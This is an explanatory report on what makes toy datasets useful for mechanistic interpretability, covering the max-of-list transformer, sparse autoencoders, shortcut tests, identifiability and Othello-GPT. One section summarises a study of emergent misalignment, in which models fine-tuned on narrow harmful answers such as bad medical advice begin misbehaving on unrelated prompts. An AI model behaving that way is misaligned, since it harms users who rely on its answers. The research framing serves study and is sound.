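# What makes a toy dataset suitable for mechanistic interpretability research

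## What is a toy dataset, and what do researchers look for in a network trained on one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out the algorithm inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm. It results from training, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs, until most of the outputs are right. To find the algorithm, researchers have to analyze the weights after training. This is very hard with a large language model, in part because nobody can write down the rule that produces human text. Many researchers therefore begin with networks trained on artificial data, whose rule can be written in one line.

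A toy dataset is data that researchers generate with a short, fully known procedure and use to train or test a small network for study. The procedure, called the generating process, is a program or probability model that produces the inputs and their correct outputs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each example is a list of four numbers drawn at random and labelled with their maximum. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and the researchers chose lists of four because that was the longest length at which they could still run a network on every list. The networks were right on 99.92% of lists on average. Researchers can therefore know the rule, every possible input and the error rate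 before they examine a network's internals.

An ordinary program for this job loops through the list and keeps the largest number it has seen so far. These networks have no loop. Each consists of 8,320 weights in a handful of tables, and a reader who knows only the rule "output the largest" can't tell what those tables contain or how the weights produce the answer.

### How a small transformer makes a prediction

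The networks are transformers, the architecture used in today's language models. A transformer reads tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. Here, each number is a token. The 64 numbers start out as arbitrary symbols with no order, so the network can only learn from training that 57 is larger than 40.

The embedding, a lookup table, first gives each token a vector, here a row of 32 numbers. A second table adds a vector for the token's position in the list. Researchers call the resulting set of vectors, one per position, the residual stream, because later parts of the network add their output to it rather than overwrite it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared channel that the other components read from and write to.

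An attention head then moves information between positions. It computes a query vector and a key vector for each position, and multiplies queries with keys to get a score for every pair of positions. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the residual stream. A mask prevents any position from drawing on later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole list. The unembedding matrix turns the last position's final vector into 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

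Gross and colleagues write the whole computation in four lines:

$$h^{(0)} = xE + P$$
$$\alpha = h^{(0)} Q K^{T} (h^{(0)})^{T} / \sqrt{d}$$
$$h^{(1)} = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha)\, h^{(0)} V O + h^{(0)}$$
$$\mathrm{logits} = h^{(1)}_{\mathrm{last}}\, U$$

Here *x* is the list, *E* and *P* are the token and position tables, *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* are the four matrices of the attention head, *d* is 32, and *U* is the unembedding. The softmax in the third line includes the mask.

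A full transformer also has MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which these networks lack. An MLP layer follows each attention step and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (setting negative values to zero, for instance), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The units in the middle are the neurons. Several attention heads side by side plus an MLP make a block, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a stack of such blocks as the architecture of every language model.

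### What the weights turned out to do

The algorithm in the largest-number networks is to attend to large numbers and copy the number that receives the attention. The attention score that the last position gives to another position hardly depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.24 each time the number at the other position increases by one. Since softmax takes exponentials, each such increase multiplies the attention by about 3.4. With the list 12, 57, 3, 40, the number 57 receives roughly a billion times as much attention as 40. The rest of the head copies the number that receives the attention by raising its logit more than any other.

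That procedure is less clear-cut than the textbook one, and it seems less reliable on some lists. In the list 56, 56, 57, 56, going by the average figures, the single 57 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 56s together get about 47%, which is uncomfortably close. Lists like that seem a good place to look for the rare mistakes. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists. The researchers had to learn all this from the weights because it doesn't follow from the task.

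### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from that input. A feature often corresponds to a direction, and the more of the property an input has, the further its activation vector lies along that direction. Size is one such feature in the largest-number networks. Gross and colleagues found that one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, accounts for nearly all the variation in the attention scores, and that the 64 numbers line up in order of size in that pattern.

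A circuit is the set of parts, and the connections between them, that carry out one computation. The largest-number network has two important circuits. One sets where the attention goes, and the other copies the number found there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of circuit analysis as finding the smallest subnetwork responsible for a behaviour. In a large model, that may mean picking a few dozen components out of thousands.

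In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other, but the interference is usually small if only a few are active on any one input. Superposition often makes a single neuron respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to understand a network by examining one neuron at a time.

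Researchers test whether part of a network matters by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove an internal activation and record what stops working. Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention score that depends on a number's position in the list, and accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Order therefore plays no role, as one would hope in a network that finds a maximum, though nothing guaranteed it.

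Patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed on a different input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". If replacing an activation with the corresponding one from "the capital of Italy is" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries the information that makes the two answers differ. The experiment cannot detect information that the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

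A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few active units from a very large set. Researchers use it to try to undo superposition, hoping that each unit is one feature. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million units into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A unit that looks meaningful to a human may also play no part in the computation, so units are only candidate features until researchers test them by intervening on them.

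### Toy datasets, toy models and narrow prompts

A toy model is a small network, regardless of the data it is trained on. A two-layer transformer trained on newspaper articles is a toy model, but the articles are not a toy dataset because nobody can state the process that generated them. The two terms are easy to confuse because small networks are often trained on artificial data, as in the largest-number example.

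A toy dataset is used to train a network, so a narrow set of prompts given to a model trained on other data doesn't count as one. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a template to produce sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", which a language model has to complete with two digits above 32. GPT-2, the model in the original study of this task, was trained on ordinary text rather than on sentences from the template, and it learned about years along with everything else. A researcher who studies it knows what a sensible answer looks like, but not what the training data contained about wars and dates or what else the same components do. Sharkey and colleagues likewise list small toy models and selected subtasks of larger models as separate objects of study. They worry that methods developed on either may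 not carry over to the settings that matter for safety.

### Discovering how networks compute, and testing the tools

Researchers use toy datasets for two purposes. One is to discover how networks compute. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda made the original case for this at the end of 2022. He described work on algorithmic tasks as interpretability "on easy mode" because the network is tiny and performs a single task, and the correct answers are known exactly. Darade and Thorat (2026) make a more recent version of the argument in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They point out that the relations in language are rarely precise enough to define a candidate algorithm, whereas arithmetic provides one. Their network has to report a given digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The formula for the digit at place *D* is ⌊*N*/*B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*, so they have a specific intermediate quantity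 to look for before they examine the network.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a 2026 series of small trained networks whose algorithms readers try to reverse-engineer, continues this work. The April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), uses the largest-number task again, in two versions. In the easier one, each number from 0 to 9 is a single token and the network has one attention layer. In the harder one, the numbers go up to 99 and are split into two tokens, tens and ones, so the two-layer network must combine the digits as well as compare the numbers. Both networks are always right and follow the same rule, but there are different things to find inside them because the numbers are written differently and the harder version has an extra layer.

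How easy it is to understand a network trained on a toy dataset depends on what counts as understanding. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One 432-weight network reads ten numbers one after another and outputs the position of the second largest, correctly about 95% of the time. ARC found one neuron that holds something close to a running maximum, which the textbook program also uses, and a few others that hold the maximum with one entry left out. ARC could not explain most of the remaining neurons, and the largest network it claims to understand more or less fully has 32 weights.

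This looks odd beside a network of 8,320 weights whose algorithm fits in a sentence. The difference is mostly due to ARC's standard, which requires calculating the network's accuracy from its weights instead of trying inputs and counting. The largest-number networks do only moderately well on a test of that kind. Gross and colleagues turned their account of the mechanism into proofs of a minimum accuracy. A proof that used a little of the account needed about a four-millionth of the computing required to check every list, and it guaranteed about 95%. Proofs that used the whole account needed even less computing but guaranteed about 70% or less, for networks that are right 99.9% of the time. The one-sentence algorithm is true but leaves out a good deal. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, got closer by estimating instead of proving. For a network that reads ten different numbers,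 Wu estimated from the weights an average probability of 0.99992 on the correct answer, against a measured 0.99990. On copies of the network with random noise in the weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high.

The other use of toy data is to test whether an interpretability tool recovers what is known to be in a network. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers checked a tool for finding circuits by running it on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. A dataset used for discovery should lead the network to learn a computation worth knowing about, but researchers don't need to know that computation in advance. For a test, they do need to know it, and it has to be complicated enough that a bad tool gets it wrong. The largest-number network has a single dominant direction, so it would be a weak test of a tool meant to separate thousands of overlapping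 features. The six criteria for judging a dataset, which run from a known generating process to tractability, therefore carry different weight in the two cases.

Knowing the answer can mean knowing the correct outputs, the variables behind the inputs or the algorithm inside the network, which are three separate things. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two trained networks as a challenge and asked solvers to find both the function that had labelled the training data and how each network worked. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes an attempt on the second network, a transformer. The solvers worked out how it assigned its labels, but argued that recovering Casper's function was hopeless because the network had never learned it. If they were right, an automatic tool that described this network accurately would have failed a test that compared its description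 with Casper's function.

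## Which properties make a dataset suitable for circuit-level analysis?

Researchers have no agreed checklist for toy datasets, and their criteria overlap but serve different purposes. In *MATS 6.0 Lee Sharkey application*, an informal research proposal from 2024, Tan wanted a network for checking whether SAEs find the right features. Tan asked for tractability (a researcher can read the true features off each input), sparsity (few features are present at once), complexity (a network can't be right on every input without learning those features) and generality (the network can do any task in its domain). In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) argue that the synthetic data used to test interpretability tools usually lacks the hierarchical structure of natural data, which limits its value as a realistic toy model.

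*Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives four criteria for synthetic tasks, but they are meant for comparing network architectures. The tasks should not be shallow, and the network should solve them without writing out its reasoning. They should not emphasize inputs longer than those in training, and they should test skills that matter in the real world. Most of these requirements, and several from other researchers, fall under six criteria.

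### A known generating process

One criterion for circuit-level analysis is that researchers have the program that produced the dataset and a record of the latent variables behind every example. The inputs and outputs alone aren't enough, because different latent variables can lead to the same output.

Researchers can use the record to decide which features to look for. Without it they have to guess, and Tan expected first guesses to be wrong. Board games are an easier case because the state of the board follows from the moves. Tan cites a network trained on Othello moves, in which researchers found 192 features, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. An SAE trained on the same network recovered only 9 of 180 board features. Researchers needed an independent account of the board to notice this failure. Tan adds, however, that these features may not be sparse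 enough for an SAE to find.

Researchers can test a dataset by computing each label from the recorded latent variables alone. Any mismatch means that the record is incomplete or the labels contain noise. They should also check that the input determines the latent variables. If two settings of a latent variable produce identical inputs, no network can distinguish them, so there is no point in searching for a feature that does.

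### Independent controls

Independent controls let a researcher change one property of the data while the others stay fixed. A small example shows why this matters.

Suppose an SAE is trained on activations that contain two true features, A and B. A third of the inputs have only A, a third have only B, and a third have both. An SAE with one unit for A and one for B has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 active units on average. An SAE with three units, one for each combination, always has exactly 1. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, since the third unit can output the sum of A's direction and B's. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active units, so the three-unit SAE has the lower loss however small the penalty is, even though its units don't match the two true features. Penalizing the size of the activations instead of their number makes the difference smaller but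 doesn't remove it. If the two directions have length one and are at right angles, the average penalty is 4/3 for the two-unit SAE and (2 + √2)/3, or about 1.14, for the three-unit SAE.

More generally, let *p*₁₀, *p*₀₁ and *p*₁₁ be the probabilities of A alone, B alone and both together. The true code uses *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ + 2*p*₁₁ active units on average, and the false one uses *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ + *p*₁₁. The false code uses *p*₁₁ fewer, which is the rate at which the features occur together. Tan describes a related example, credited to Jake Mendel, in which A and B never occur together and the third case is an input with neither. An SAE could also learn one unit per case here, but a penalty on active units would discourage this because the true code averages only 2/3 of a unit.

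When an SAE trained on a language model has a third unit for the combination of two concepts, the model may really have a separate feature for that combination, or the SAE may have produced the unit to reduce its sparsity penalty. Researchers will find it hard to tell which if they can't change how often the two concepts occur together in the model's training text. With toy data, they can keep each of two separate features active on 10% of the inputs and raise the rate at which they coincide from 1%, the rate expected by chance, to 9%. Using the third unit in place of the other two when they coincide then cuts the number of active units by 45%, up from 5%. If the third unit appears as the rate rises, co-occurrence is very probably the cause. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial features with adjustable structure for the same reason, since researchers can't diagnose why SAEs score poorly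 without the true features.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a much larger dataset around independent controls. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, begins to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They wanted to know whether the misbehaviour depends on a prompt's domain (its topic) or its task (what the model has to do).

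Their generator starts from a pool of hidden steps, each of which stands for an idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. A domain is a set of 16 steps plus the probabilities of moving from one to another. To make a prompt, the generator takes a random walk of three to six steps through the domain and turns each step into two to five tokens using that step's own small grammar, so the same step can look different each time. The task determines which steps of the walk form the answer. Every task has two valid answers, for example the last step or the first, and the researchers simply call one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They train a network the size of GPT-2 small on both kinds of answer, fine-tune it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then briefly fine-tune it on misaligned answers for one domain and one task.

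Askin and colleagues can vary three things separately:

- To vary domain similarity, they keep some of a reference domain's 16 steps and replace the rest. In the smaller version of the dataset, three domains keep 13, 10 and 7 steps.
- To vary task similarity, they use four tasks in which the answer is the first step that belongs to a particular set of 32 steps. The sets for three of the tasks share 28, 24 and 16 steps with the set for the fourth.
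- To vary the pretraining data, they change the share of misaligned answers from 32.5% to 100%.

They also compare tasks by hardness, which they measure by the network's accuracy and don't set directly. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because it covers only six tasks, which differ in other ways too.

Misalignment spread further when the domain or the task was more similar to the one used in fine-tuning, and task similarity mattered more. To compare this with natural language, the researchers fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on medical, financial and sports prompts, each in four forms: advice, tutoring, critique and summarization. Bad answers again spread easily between topics and less easily between forms of request. The agreement is encouraging but only qualitative. The synthetic "misaligned" answers aren't harmful in any sense, and nobody has a common scale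 for comparing the distance between medicine and finance with the distance between advice and summarization.

Control over the pretraining data makes it possible to measure how misaligned answers in pretraining affect their later spread to other prompts. On the hardest task, a larger share of misaligned answers in pretraining roughly doubled that spread, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made almost no difference. Testing this in natural language would require training large models from scratch several times, and Askin and colleagues leave open whether the result holds there.

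A researcher can check that settings are independent by changing one, regenerating the data and measuring everything that was supposed to stay the same. This dataset passes only approximately, because each task also removes a random selection of the possible moves between steps, so changing the task changes the prompts slightly.

### No shortcut

A shortcut is a simpler rule that still gives the right answer on most or all of the data. If one exists, a network may well learn it, and the researcher will then search for an algorithm the network never learned. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the shortcut is also accurate.

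Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, designed a synthetic task with this problem in mind. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular integer occurs more often than another, such as whether there are more 80s than 40s. Two numbers at the start of the sequence determine which pair to compare. Every sequence also contains a distractor pair, whose counts match the right label exactly half the time, so a network that relies on the distractor does no better than chance. Hase and Bansal can raise this rate, but at 100% both pairs would always give the same label, and no amount of this data would show which pair a network uses.

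They still missed a shortcut. When they removed the first number, the index, which a network supposedly needs to identify the right pair, their models learned the task anyway. They suspect the models counted the integers, since the ones that occur unusually often are likely to be the ones that matter. A good general test for shortcuts is to delete something the intended rule requires, retrain, and check whether accuracy falls to chance.

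It also helps to list the simplest rival rules and count how often each gives the same answer as the intended rule. Askin and colleagues' data shows how easy it is to overlook one. In one of their tasks, the aligned answer is the step that makes up more than half of the walk, or the last step if no step does. Their graphs have no moves from a step to itself, so a step never occurs twice in a row. A step can then fill more than half of a walk only if the walk has an odd length and the step is in every odd position, including the last. The last step is therefore always the right answer, so the network can solve the task without counting.

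That is also the aligned rule in the task whose answer is the last or first step. The misaligned answers to the two tasks nearly always coincide too. Yet Askin and colleagues call the two tasks structurally distinct when noting how little misalignment spread from one to the other. If the walks follow their description, the tasks are almost the same function, and the lack of spread needs another explanation. The different labels that introduce the tasks may be part of that explanation.

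Memorization is also a shortcut, and Tan distinguishes a network that has learned the rule from one that stores training examples and answers by looking up the nearest one. Testing on inputs that resemble the training examples can't distinguish the two, so the held-out inputs should include combinations whose correct answer differs from that of the nearest training example.

### Enough interacting structure

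In a suitable dataset, the correct output depends on several sub-computations, some of which use the results of others. A one-step task gives researchers little chance to learn how parts of a network work together, and it is too easy a test for a tool meant to find connections between those parts.

Desai, Guo and Sengamedu (2024), in *LoLaMeMe*, complain that existing synthetic tasks, among them modular addition and recalling an item from a list, involve few operators. Understanding real language takes more operators, a large store of memorized facts and reasoning over those facts. Their own dataset consists of short programs such as:

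$$a = 2;\quad b = 1;\quad c = (a/b) + X;\quad e = c \cdot Y;\quad \mathrm{print}(e)$$

The capital letters are global variables. Their values are the same throughout the training data, and the network has to memorize them because the test programs don't define them. If *X* is 3 and *Y* is 4, then *c* is 5 and the output is 20. To produce this output, the network must read *a* and *b* from the program, recall *X* and *Y*, and do the arithmetic in the right order. Some programs also contain irrelevant lines. Variables have hidden types, which depend on the first letter of the name and can change the value of an expression.

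I think most people who have traced a circuit would say that the number of operators matters less than whether they depend on each other. The example has multiple operators that depend on each other.

A dataset of fifty unrelated lookups would have many operators, but they wouldn't interact. In the program above they do interact, so a mistake in *c* carries over into *e*.

One way to test whether a task requires the intended chain of steps is to train networks with fewer layers. If a single layer solves the task, the chain isn't necessary. *Physics of Language Models* excludes copying and associative recall (finding the item that went with a given cue earlier in the input) because small, shallow models solve them easily. Another test uses only the program that generates the data. Researchers replace one intermediate value with a wrong one and count how often the final output changes. If it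 rarely changes, a network can usually produce the right output without computing that value.

### Natural statistics

A dataset has natural statistics if its latent variables occur and combine roughly as concepts do in real data. Brill and Carlson base their argument on four properties.

Natural data is sparse, meaning the concepts relevant to a prediction occur rarely, and together even more rarely. Most sentences, for example, are about neither chess nor kidney disease. This sparsity makes superposition workable.

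It is also hierarchical, in two ways. In a taxonomic hierarchy, classes contain subclasses, as animals include dogs. In a compositional hierarchy, wholes have parts, as a sentence has phrases. Brill and Carlson cite the behaviour of SAEs as evidence that language models learn this structure. A unit for a broad concept in a smaller SAE often splits into several units for narrower concepts in a larger one. If features were merely sparse, the larger SAE would find the same features as the smaller one plus some new ones. Brill and Carlson's percolation dataset has only the taxonomic kind of hierarchy.

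Low-dimensional data varies in far fewer independent ways than its input vectors have components. Learning an arbitrary continuous function of *d* variables to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ examples. For an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples with four variables and 10¹⁰⁰ with a hundred. People and machines learn from natural data, so that data must have a good deal of structure that reduces the number of examples needed.

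Natural data tends to follow power laws, in which a few categories are very common and many others are rare. In the best-known case, Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. *SynthSAEBench* includes this distribution, along with hierarchy and correlation between features.

To test how closely a toy dataset resembles natural data, researchers can measure the same statistics in both: how many latent variables are active at once, how steeply their frequencies fall, and how often one occurs given another. This is the least conclusive of the tests for the six criteria because nobody has a list of the latent variables behind human text, so researchers have to use stand-ins such as words or topics.

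### Tractability

A dataset is tractable if a small network can solve the task almost perfectly and researchers can check their claims on all or most of the inputs. Tan instead uses "tractable" to mean that researchers can read the true features off an input, which this report treats as part of having a known generating process.

Near-perfect accuracy matters because a network that makes many mistakes may not use the variables in the generating process at all. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain predictions, notes that researchers can derive the correct explanation from synthetic data, but it may not fit an imperfect network trained on that data. Tan suggests that researchers can still compare tools on a network that has learned only some of the true features, because every tool will miss the others. That seems too optimistic, because a tool that reports a feature the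 network never learned would score better than one that correctly leaves it out.

The first part of the test is to measure accuracy on new inputs. For the second, it is best to check every possible input, as with the 16.8 million lists in the largest-number task. If there are too many inputs, researchers can check a random sample, but a claim that holds for all 10,000 inputs in a sample could still fail on up to about 3 in 10,000 inputs overall (at 95% confidence). Askin and colleagues use roughly 100 to 130 test prompts for each combination of domain and task in the smaller version of their dataset. That is enough to detect a large shift in behaviour, but not to establish that a proposed algorithm is exactly right.

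### Where the criteria conflict

Desai and colleagues' dataset shows that extra structure can make a dataset much harder to learn. GPT-2, trained on it from scratch, gave exactly the right output for 0.7% of the test programs that relied on remembered variables. The best of the hybrid architectures they tried reached 36%. With about 41 million training programs and no global variables, the figures rose to 19% for GPT-2 and 68% for the best hybrid. The dataset is useful for comparing architectures but close to useless for circuit analysis, because a network that is wrong on 99% of programs has no working algorithm to find.

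*Physics of Language Models* rejects tasks that small, shallow networks solve easily, but those networks are the easiest to analyze. The best compromise is probably a task that needs two or three layers.

Natural statistics also make a task harder to learn and to check. If 10,000 latent variables follow Zipf's law, a training set of 100,000 examples with one variable each would include the rarest variable about once. The network will probably get that case wrong, and a random test sample probably won't reveal the mistake. Researchers can cut off the tail to get near-perfect accuracy, but this makes the data less natural.

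Independent controls are hard to combine with hierarchy because if every dog is an animal, no setting can produce dogs without animals. Correlation is less of a problem, as long as the researcher can adjust its strength. Several projects look for a middle ground between small algorithmic tasks and ordinary text. *TinySQL* (2025) uses database queries, and *SimpleStories* responds to a request from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, for a less formulaic replacement for the children's stories in TinyStories.

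The two uses of toy data call for different compromises. For discovering how networks compute, tractability and the absence of shortcuts matter most, because the researcher has to work out an unknown algorithm from the weights and needs to know that it performs the intended task. Whether the algorithm is worth that effort depends on whether the data has interacting structure. Natural statistics matter less, unless the researcher wants to draw conclusions about language models.

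For testing a tool, recorded latent variables and independent controls matter most, because the tester needs to know whether the tool failed and why. Natural statistics matter much more for testing than for discovery, because an SAE that works on independent, equally common features may fail once features overlap or form hierarchies, as the example with A and B suggests. The network can be larger, since nobody has to read all of its weights by hand. But a dataset records only how its examples were generated, not the algorithm the network learned. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that it is difficult to validate a method for finding a network's algorithm when the true algorithm is unknown.

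## Does knowing the rule behind the data reveal the algorithm the network learned?

Knowing the rule behind the data doesn't reveal the network's algorithm, because many algorithms give the same outputs. Programmers can sort a list in dozens of ways, and the sorted list looks the same each time.

### Three kinds of ground truth

When researchers say that a toy dataset has "known ground truth", they can mean any of three things. Task ground truth is the correct output for every input. Latent ground truth is the value of the latent variables behind each input. Mechanism ground truth is the algorithm that the trained network runs. Suppose a network reads the moves from a game of the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next. The legal next moves are the task ground truth. The positions of the discs are the latent ground truth, since the list of moves determines them but doesn't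 show them. The mechanism ground truth is the algorithm the network uses to get from the list of moves to its predictions.

A toy dataset always supplies the task ground truth, because the generating process produces the correct outputs. It often supplies the latent ground truth too, if researchers record the latent variables. It never supplies the mechanism ground truth by itself, because the network learns its algorithm during training. Researchers can build an algorithm into a network themselves, but then they haven't discovered the mechanism.

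In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carry this information, the researchers replaced some units' activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that sequence. The smallest set of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

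The task was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. But the number of units is only a rough guide to the algorithm, because two networks could spread the same algorithm over different numbers of units, and the count also depends on the 90% threshold. Modular addition, for which researchers have proposed rival algorithms, is a clearer case.

### How many explanations pass the usual tests?

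In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data. For example, if you can only weigh two parcels together, you can't work out the weight of each, however many times you weigh them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. In the paper, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use.

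Méloux and colleagues chose a task so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried both of the usual ways to explain such a network.

One way to look for the learned algorithm is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers tested candidate circuits by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid labellings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

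The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The researchers replaced a neuron's value with its value from another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs match. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

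As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation.

These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of one circuit in another XOR network. One neuron there becomes less active as the number of 1s in the input rises from zero to two. It counts as a "not both" gate with a low cut-off and a "neither" gate with a high one, but both labels describe this same pattern. Two of the four formulas that passed the patching test in that network also differ only in that 0s and 1s are swapped.

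Other labellings differ only in situations that never arise. Let *P* be 1 when the two inputs are equal, and let *Q* be 1 unless both inputs are 1. One labelling computes the output as "not *P*", and another computes it as "*Q* and not *P*". The two outputs differ only when *P* and *Q* are both 0, which is impossible because the inputs would have to be unequal and both 1.

Some of the ambiguity is real, though. In the same network, two neurons each passed the patching test as the place that holds "at least one input is 1". It isn't obvious which of them a correct explanation should name, or whether it should name both.

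XOR has only four distinct inputs, so the data leaves most of the network's possible internal states untested. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four. They had expected this because a network that has to compute more functions should use its neurons more efficiently. This is a reason to prefer datasets that require several computations over a single tiny task, though the extra gates didn't make the explanation unique.

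### Asking the network more questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance.

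Something similar can happen with neural networks. In the paper, linear probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations) could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT. But probes on copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and probes on the real BERT didn't beat them by a statistically significant margin at any layer. Comparing a trained network with random ones can catch this kind of mistake, but it can't help when the trained network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, which the paper calls overdetermination.

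The paper's remedy is to state exactly which questions an explanation has to answer. Its error is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\,\big[\,D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\,\big]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, μ is the distribution of questions *q*, and *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if no other permitted explanation has an error as low.

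In the paper's minimal example, a network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals *X*. The network still works if researchers delete one node by setting it to 0. Three circuits therefore pass the test: *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because *A* and *B* are the same size.

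Interventions on single nodes break the tie. The table gives the output for *X* = 0 and the prediction of each explanation:

| Question | Network | *A* only | *B* only | *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *A* to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *B* to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both nodes is always right. If one candidate explanation is correct on every question, as here, extra questions can only rule out other candidates.

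The example is easy because everyone can see where the two pathways are. In a larger network, the hard part is finding interventions that would separate the candidates. Patching is an intervention, but 159 placements passed the patching test in the XOR network.

Researchers disagree about how much the remaining ambiguity matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common ones. But the parts specific to one kind of word also worked on the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits represented the same computation.

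They also used a toy dataset to check that their tests could detect a real difference. A cue indicated whether small transformers should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory. Ablation showed that the models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this difference. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that accurate circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. I don't think these results contradict each other. Two circuits are rival explanations only if some test would give different results depending on which is right, and that has to be checked case by case.

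### Othello: exact rules and a disputed method

Othello shows how far researchers can get with exact ground truth for both the task and its latent variables. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the board. Each move is one of 60 tokens. In the synthetic version of the data, moves are chosen at random from the legal ones, so there is no strategy to learn. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the network can't read the board directly from the list of moves.

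The evidence that the network represents the board is strong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes could read the state of each square almost perfectly when the squares were labeled "mine", "yours" and "empty". A program that records the game would more naturally store "black" and "white". Both labelings contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, so even when we know the true hidden state behind the data, we may have it in a form that the network doesn't use.

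The network also uses this information. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, changed activations along the directions the probes had found, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar board features.

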